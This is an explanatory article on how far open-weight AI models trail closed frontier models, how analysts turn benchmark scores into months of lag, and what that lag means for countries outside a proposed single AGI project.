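# The Lag Between Frontier and Open-Weight AI Models as a Fallback for Countries Outside a Single AGI Project

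## What is the open-weight lag, and why would a country outside a single AGI project care about it?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep them on company servers and sell access over the internet. The open-weight lag is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months over the first five months of 2026.

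Several writers have proposed that one government, or a group of governments acting together, should take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost any paid work more cheaply than a person. Countries outside such a project would want to know what they could still do on their own. Their most likely fallback is running open-weight models, and the lag between those models and frontier models is the usual measure of how good that fallback is.

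### Weights, benchmarks and the frontier

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. A developer finds them by training, in which software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the output. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but the result is a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, run the model, and change the model's behaviour by training it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning.

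Users of a closed model don't get its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text, and gives ChatGPT in a web browser as an example. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights and enough code to run them. Many of the strong open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published some too.

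An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers often publish a model's weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Having a copy of one model therefore does not give a country the ability to make the next. However, once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies.

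Showing that one model trails another requires scoring both. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, such as science exam questions or bugs to fix in a program. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, so Epoch AI and others combine many of them into a single capability score. The frontier is the most capable set of models at a given date. The public frontier includes only models that developers have released, while the internal frontier also includes those they have built but not released. Published lags generally leave out the internal frontier because outsiders cannot test unreleased models. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a research system from May 2026, as unreleased and has no capability score for it.

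The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag using the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In its June 2026 example, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51. The first closed model to score at least 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. By this measure, someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 had roughly what OpenAI's customers had been using since March. By then, however, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

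"Four months behind" therefore means that the best closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model four months ago. We can expect open-weight models to match today's closed frontier four months from now only if both keep up their recent pace.

### Proposals for a single project

The main argument for a single project is that competing developers have reason to cut corners on safety, while a developer without rivals could slow down or stop at a dangerous moment. The proposals differ mainly in who would hold the monopoly.

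In the national version of a single AGI project, one government, in practice the United States, gathers its leading AI companies into one effort, often called a Manhattan Project for AI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one Western project with several competing ones. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people, for less money. A lone project has no such incentive, so Forethought expects that the rest of the world would get less access to advanced AI. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but that policy would be easier to reverse than the pressure of a rival project. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, was that centralising would do more harm than good because it concentrates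 power.

Others would put a coalition of democracies in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a strategy in which such a coalition gains a clear, if only temporary, advantage in powerful AI. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against this "entente" strategy, argues that an AGI race with China would have no human winners. Amodei's coalition is closer to an alliance than to a single developer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan for an actual institution, including a draft treaty, and tentatively favours creating one.

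The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental body that ran an early satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus some countries that chipmaking depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but releasing model weights would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

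Forethought also describes what non-members would get. A country that agrees not to train frontier models is "in good standing" and receives cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a slice of a 10% equity pool. Half of that pool is split equally among countries, which would give each of 150 countries about 0.03% of the project. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so most of these countries would collect a dividend but have no say in decisions. A country that refuses loses these benefits, and members exclude it from AI-related trade.

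The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is a broader scheme that could include China from the start. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI, under a treaty that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion. A moratorium would forbid training runs anywhere else above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and would have cloud-computing companies enforce it. Any state could join, and members would share the benefits equitably. States that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. A companion plan, *Taking control* (2023), describes MAGIC as "the world's only artificial general intelligence project".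 Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether such a moratorium is politically feasible.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any government has set up a single AGI project, alone or with others. The American Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme to double scientific productivity within a decade by using AI, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The companies involved still compete with one another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD are among the firms contributing $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The American AI companies had not been nationalised by the end of October, when Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

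The closest thing to a joint development project is the European Future AI Initiative. Seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026 to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The initiative has no monopoly and does not seek one. Other international efforts concern rules and cooperation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation with Chinese backing, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control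 call*.

A government could be running an AGI project in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the United States hid the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946 while up to 130,000 people worked on it. But a monopoly would be harder to hide than a laboratory, because rival developers would have to stop.

### What a country outside the project could do

A country outside a single AGI project would have no share in its weights, know-how or decisions. The country could buy access on the project's terms, build its own frontier models, or run open-weight models.

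Buying access would probably give an outside country the best models, for as long as the seller kept selling. Even ordinary commercial access is less stable than it looks. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's ability to tell whether a number is prime shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those versions of GPT-3.5. Companies make such changes for business reasons, but a project that answers to governments could also change or cut off access for political reasons. The Intelsat plan explicitly makes access depend on good behaviour.

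Building its own frontier models would free a country from that dependence, but few could afford it. In July 2026 the European Union opened a €30 billion call for up to seven large AI computing sites, but only about €1 billion was committed and the chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The new European laboratory starts with a little over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Forethought estimates that on present trends the largest single training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A country that tried anyway would also lose its good standing under the Intelsat plan, and under MAGIC it would have to do without the members' chips.

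A country can run an open-weight model without anyone's continuing consent. Once it has downloaded the file, it can keep using the same version for as long as it has machines to run it on. Licence terms restrain it very little. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Good standing in the Intelsat plan depends on whether a country trains frontier models, so a country could apparently run downloaded models and still buy access from the project.

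Open-weight models are the fallback for a country that gets nothing from the project and cannot afford to build its own. Bargaining theory calls this the outside option. Its quality matters even to a country that never uses it, because it limits what the project can demand in return for access. A government that can already run a model nearly as good as the project's will give up only what the difference is worth to it, whether in money, military bases or votes at the United Nations. A government with nothing comparable has to weigh each demand against going without advanced AI altogether.

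A single AGI project might offer generous terms even to countries with no fallback. Forethought wants non-members to benefit from the project, partly so that they have less reason to steal its weights or race against it, and a project might follow this advice. But its generosity would last only as long as its leaders thought it wise, whereas a country could keep using an open-weight model it had already downloaded even if they changed their minds.

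### Two claims about the lag

The case for open-weight models as a fallback for excluded countries rests on two claims. The first is that a short lag would make exclusion tolerable, because a country a few months behind could still run its firms, hospitals and defences well enough. The second is that the lag would stay short once a single project existed. These claims are independent, and the lag measured in today's competitive market is not enough to establish either.

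A four-month lag does not by itself show that exclusion is tolerable, because its importance depends on how much models improve in that time. If they improve slowly, a country four months behind misses little. But Forethought takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development so much that the efficiency of its algorithms rises 100,000-fold within a year. In that case, models four months apart could be quite different technologies.

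The lag might not stay short under a single project. The figures for it come from a market in which several developers sell their best models to the public and other companies find it worthwhile to publish weights. A single project might sell much less, guard its methods far more closely and spend several times as much on training. It might also stop others from training at all. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.9 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three open-weight models exceed the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023 and expected to lower over time. Under MAGIC, a country could perhaps keep running the copies it already had, but no company in a member state could lawfully train their successors.

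## How is a difference between models turned into a number of months?

DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 Pro in April 2026, and within two months analysts had estimated that it was anywhere from two to eight months behind the closed frontier. Release dates are public, so the estimates differ because the analysts used different methods. To estimate a lag, an analyst has to score the models on a common scale and then choose a rule for picking the date when closed models were equally good. Reasonable choices at either step can double the estimated lag.

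### The lag and the score gap

A chart of capability over time can show one line that rises in steps as better closed models come out, and a lower line that does the same for open-weight models. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. The vertical distance is the score gap, the difference in capability between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same day.

The lag and the score gap can move separately. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined capability score. The best closed model that day, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about 6 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap widened to almost 8 points. The lag grew by only three days, because a new best model does not change the date when closed models first reached Kimi's level.

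For early 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). But it also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months rather than four. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is also 8 points, and GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. Much of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI's lag study treats near-ties, which is explained below.

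ECI points mean nothing by themselves, but Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. If that relationship still held in 2026, a gap of 8 points would mean that the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

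### Scoring models with item response theory

Raw benchmark percentages are hard to compare across tests. Going from 90% to 95% on an easy test is not the same improvement as going from 40% to 45% on a hard one, and evaluators rarely run every model on every test. Examiners solved the same problem for pupils who sat different exams by using item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

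In the simplest version, a model has an ability θ and a question has a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model answers correctly is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Fitting the statistical model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for all the right and wrong answers. A model that solves questions most others fail gets a high ability, and a question that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty.

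The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same question, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. A fixed lead in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses this one-parameter version, treating AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Its scale comes from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

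The ECI starts from the same idea but uses a model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to single questions. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability sharply, but only if their ability is close to its difficulty, because models far above that level all score near 100% and models far below it all score near zero.

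The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. It fits all the models together, so adding new results can slightly change the scores of old models. A shift of a fraction of a point can change which closed model an open-weight model has matched, and so change the measured lag.

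### Four rules for finding the date

Once the models have scores, the analyst needs a rule to date when closed models were as good as a given open-weight model. The simplest is to find the closed model that performs most like it and use that model's release date. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it performed similarly to GPT-5, which is about eight months older. CAISI also drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models, and the American line was ahead by roughly eight months. The weakness of the nearest-model rule is that the answer depends on which closed models the analyst considers.

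The first-date rule is a stricter procedure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The 3.4-month lag for GLM-5.2 in yaroslavvb's blog post comes from the same rule. Closed models improve in jumps, so the first one to match an open-weight model is usually somewhat better than it, which makes the rule slightly generous to open-weight models.

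The first-date rule works with any scale, but comparisons over several years need a scale that treats old and new models fairly. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version. yaroslavvb applied one version of the Intelligence Index to every model. Its tests are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 score near the floor and their order is noisy. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge all historical models by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to its own era. IRT reduces this problem by linking old and new tests through the models that took both.

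Epoch AI's lag study accounts for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI picked the open-weight model with the highest ECI. It then searched back through the record-holding models for the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than this open-weight model. The lag for each day is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

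Epoch AI used the bootstrap to define "significantly better." It drew random samples, with replacement, from its table of benchmark scores, so a sample could repeat some scores and omit others. It refitted the ECI on each sample and compared the open-weight model with each past leader within the same refit. If the open-weight model was ahead of a leader in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.

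This test counts near-ties as ties and gives an average lag of four months. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. Noisier scores also shorten the lag measured by the 5% test, because they make it easier for an open-weight model to score higher in one refit out of twenty. The 5% test is sensible for the claim that closed models are clearly ahead, but the six-month figure is the better guide for a country asking whether its fallback is as good as an older closed model.

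The fourth method, threshold crossing, does not require a combined score. The analyst sets levels on each benchmark, for example every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a level and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, so if they were the first closed and open-weight models to pass some level, the gap at that level is 130 days. The analyst then averages the gaps over many levels and benchmarks.

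Threshold crossing is subject to a bias called the winner's curse. A measured score reflects both ability and luck, and the first model to pass a level is more likely than most to have been lucky. If evaluators test more closed models than open-weight ones, the closed side has more chances at an early lucky crossing, and the gap looks longer than it is. If nobody ran an important model on a benchmark, the analyst also has to judge whether it would have crossed a level first and, if so, drop that level.

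### One model under every rule

The table shows how much the lag for Kimi K2.6 depends on the rule used to calculate it. Each lag runs to the model's release on 20 April 2026. The scores are Epoch AI's central ECI estimates, and Kimi's is 151.6.

| Rule | What sets the date | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest closed model of any kind | Gemini 3 Flash (150.9), 17 December 2025 | 124 days |
| Nearest closed model that set a record when it came out | GPT-5 Pro (150.2), 7 October 2025 | 195 days |
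| First closed model to match or beat it | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| Last day on which the closed leader scored lower | The day before Gemini 3 Pro's release | 154 days |
| Threshold crossing at 150 and 151 points | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro | 256 and 153 days, average about 205 |

The nearest-model rule is the most fragile. Gemini 3 Flash is closest in score, but it was a smaller, cheaper model that trailed Google's own Gemini 3 Pro when it came out, so it is a poor guide to where the frontier was. Among the record-setters, GPT-5 Pro is closest. An analyst who overlooked it and used GPT-5 would get a lag of 256 days. The two models are only 0.2 ECI points apart, yet choosing one over the other changes the lag by two months. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a difference that small is almost meaningless.

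Epoch AI's 5% test would probably shorten the 154 days. Kimi K2.6's lag at release would fall to 75 days if it beat Gemini 3 Pro and the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro in more than 5% of refits, but not Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February 2026. Checking this would require the individual refits, which the published intervals do not show.

Threshold crossing gives the longest lag because it counts every level that the model was the first open-weight model to reach. GPT-5 reached 150 points more than eight months before any open-weight model that Epoch AI had scored. The first-date rule excludes this wait because it is based only on the highest level that Kimi reached.

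### How the lag grows between releases

After an open-weight model is released, the lag grows by a day each day until a better one comes out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Raschka found that it had matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a new open-weight leader comes out. By the first-date rule and Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind when it came out on 27 January 2026. The lag reached 255 days on 19 April, and Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153 the next day. A chart of lags at release shows only the low points. If a new leader came out every three months, each three months behind at release, a country that always ran the best open-weight model would be four and a half months behind on average.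 Epoch AI's daily average includes the growth in the lag between releases, which partly offsets its lenient treatment of near-ties.

All these figures measure past gaps. A country planning its fallback would rather know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens. Even for recent closed models, the data are biased towards short gaps, because only the quick catch-ups have finished. For example, none of the open-weight models that Epoch AI had scored by 28 May 2026 had matched Gemini 3 Pro, released 191 days earlier.

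In the backward view, the 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 are the lag in January 2025, when R1 came out. In the forward view, they are the gap that opened in September 2024, when o1-preview came out. Plotting the same gaps against closed-model release dates therefore shifts the curve to the left and leaves its most recent part missing.

Extending a past trend into the future can go badly wrong. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), the AI company Doubleword fitted a straight line to past lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Those lags had shrunk since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using the firm's Progress Index.

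### Why estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from two months to eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, a day after GPT-5.5. The yaroslavvb blog matched it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and got a lag of 2.2 months, the smallest in the blog's record. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own benchmark results as putting V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But CAISI's own tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

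The rule explains little of this difference, since both yaroslavvb and CAISI matched V4 Pro with a closed model and counted back to that model's release. They matched it with different models because they used different tests. CAISI published these results for V4 Pro and two American models, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
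| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
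| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |

V4 Pro looks like a frontier model on the first six tests, and it beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It falls far behind on the last three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. Two of these, PortBench and the semi-private puzzles, have questions the public cannot see, and the third is a selection of difficult challenges that CAISI compiled.

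On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro scores 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or roughly 13. Given the margin of error of 28 points on each score, the multiplier could be between about 10 and 16. GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it 50% of the time, and nearly 60% of the time if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time.

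The percentages in the table seem to show a smaller difference than 13 to 1. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5's 79% and V4 Pro's 46% give an odds ratio of only about 4 to 1. Part of the reason is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro solved 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, it would average 50%. With odds 13 times higher on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99% and 58%, for an average of 79%, and the odds ratio between the two averages would again be about 4 to 1. The rest of the variation reflects real differences between kinds of work. V4 Pro equals GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics tests, for example, so 13 to 1 is only an average.

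### Tuning to public benchmarks

The most likely reason V4 Pro does better on public tests is that developers can train towards them. The questions may end up in the training data, or a developer may keep adjusting its methods until its public scores rise. Either can raise scores without an equal gain on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its own estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that open-weight developers optimize more for public ones. Closed developers can tune to public tests too, so the estimate is distorted only to the extent that one side does so more than the other.

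Developers add to the effect by choosing which results to publish. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it in July 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier. Epoch AI limits this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are favorable to the developer.

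The evidence that V4 Pro was tuned to public benchmarks is still indirect. The tests on which it did badly are private or newly assembled, but they also demand long chains of actions or unfamiliar reasoning, and V4 Pro might be weaker at those. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 percentage points on PortBench but by only 5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which involves similar software work and has public questions. Tuning would produce this pattern, although SWE-Bench Verified may also be too easy to separate the models. For an excluded country, the cause matters less than the size of the drop. Its hospitals and ministries would give the model work that appears in no public benchmark, so results on unseen tests are the better guide to how well the model would perform there.

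### Objections to CAISI's estimate

CAISI is an American government body judging a Chinese rival, so readers may suspect that it chose tests on which V4 Pro would look bad. CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance, which rules out selecting benchmarks by their results, but the weighting still affects the lag. Each domain counts equally, so the single cyber benchmark and the single abstract-reasoning benchmark each weigh as much as the three mathematics tests together. Cyber and abstract reasoning are two of V4 Pro's weakest areas, so weighting every benchmark equally would probably have shortened the lag. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only a subset of the tasks.

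Faulty set-up could also make an open-weight model look worse than it is, since someone other than its developer has to install and configure it. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that the model itself was working properly. That result is weaker evidence about tasks in which a model has to take many steps with software tools. For those tasks, CAISI ran every model in the same generic framework under a fixed budget, which makes the comparison even but may suit some models better than others. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for such reasons. This is less of a concern for ARC-AGI-2, which consists of puzzles.

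Outsiders cannot rerun the private tests either. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its method, but it has to keep the questions secret because developers can soon tune their models to a published test. The best available check is to compare CAISI's results with other people's tests. On a September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That is nearer to CAISI's figure than to DeepSeek's, though the test covers one narrow skill and a later generation of models.

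The one-parameter formula also simplifies by assuming that every task separates strong from weak models equally well, whereas Epoch AI's slopes for WeirdML and ARC-AGI differ by more than a factor of two. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. The formula also assumes that a single ability underlies all the scores, which fits V4 Pro badly. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6, then less than three months old, in mathematics but well behind it on program porting, hacking and puzzles. A country that mainly needed mathematics would have had a much better fallback than "eight months" suggests.

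CAISI's general finding that the American frontier leads by roughly eight months is a comparison of countries, not of closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI made the same comparison using the ECI and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. China's best models include closed ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights an excluded country could not download. If the best Chinese model were closed, the gap between the countries would be shorter than the lag for a country relying on open weights. In the V4 Pro evaluation, the two were the same because the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested was also one that anyone could download.

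## How far behind have open-weight models been since 2023?

Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Since 2025, most estimates of their lag in general capability have been between three and six months, and on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The lag changes abruptly with each release and depends on which tests an analyst picks, so analysts studying the same models still disagree about whether it is shrinking.

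### Catching up with GPT-4

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis judged Meta's Llama 2 70B, from mid-2023, to be the first open-weight model to approach the frontier. They compared it with OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on four benchmarks of the time, covering school mathematics, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. They scaled each benchmark so that the best result of the period counted as 100, then averaged the four. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. The stronger GPT-4 was already on sale.

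In 2024 the lag was about a year, according to an Epoch AI report that TIME covered. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

Other measures put Llama 3.1 405B much closer to the frontier. Raschka has it 71 days behind at release, matching it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. On the ECI, Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of that summer, so there was no lag for seven weeks. These figures are consistent with the 16-month lag, which is how long open models took to reach GPT-4's level. The 71 days is how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models at the higher level it reached.

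The frontier had barely advanced while open-weight developers were catching up. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than more capable. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on their four benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. But OpenAI had advanced the frontier again three months earlier by releasing o1-preview, the first reasoning model.

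### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Many people concluded that open-weight models had caught up, partly because o1-preview's lead seemed to have lasted four months, while GPT-4's had lasted well over a year. On the reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model, while Llama 2 had started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. An Epoch AI newsletter that month described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had released the full o1 only on 5 December 2024, so a true equal would have been less than seven weeks behind. Shares that depended on AI spending fell sharply, then recovered.

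R1 compared less well with closed models in later tests. The WeirdML benchmark asks models to write code for 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and scores them on the best of five tries in each run, averaged over several runs of every task. On these tasks, R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model but did not match the closed ones, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 still scored below o1. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek but did no better. Eleven months after o1-preview appeared, no open-weight model had matched o1 on WeirdML.

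That is one benchmark with few data points, and the article describes its conclusions as tentative. But Cloutier and colleagues, using different tests, also found a lag longer than 130 days. On their reasoning benchmarks, open-weight models did not close the initial gap until the May 2025 version of R1, eight and a half months after o1-preview. They add that no one used the original R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic earns its revenue.

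The 130-day lag is therefore a fair figure for R1 on one broad index, but a poor guide to what someone could do with the model. A country that downloaded R1 in January 2025 got a model that was close to o1-preview on exam-style questions but clearly weaker at unfamiliar programming. It would have waited at least another four months for an open-weight model that matched o1-preview on harder reasoning tests, and longer for one that matched it on WeirdML.

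### Averages for 2023 to mid-2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It averaged the time open-weight models took to match closed models at each capability level both had reached. The lag varied widely between levels. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, though only because Epoch AI treated the difference between their scores, 125 and 126, as noise. Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about a month.

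Epoch AI described its four-month lag for January to May 2026 as slightly more than this earlier average. The increase is weak evidence that the lag was growing, because four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and the two studies averaged differently, the first over capability levels and the second over days. The average score gap was 7 ECI points in the first study and 8 in the second, a difference that is also well within the uncertainty.

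Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses task length instead of benchmark scores to measure the lag. It fits trend lines to METR's time horizons and finds that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. Its closed-model trend doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and an open-weight model with a horizon 1.74 times shorter would manage about seven. Mozilla estimates that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, and that the difference matters mostly for tasks of eight to twelve hours.

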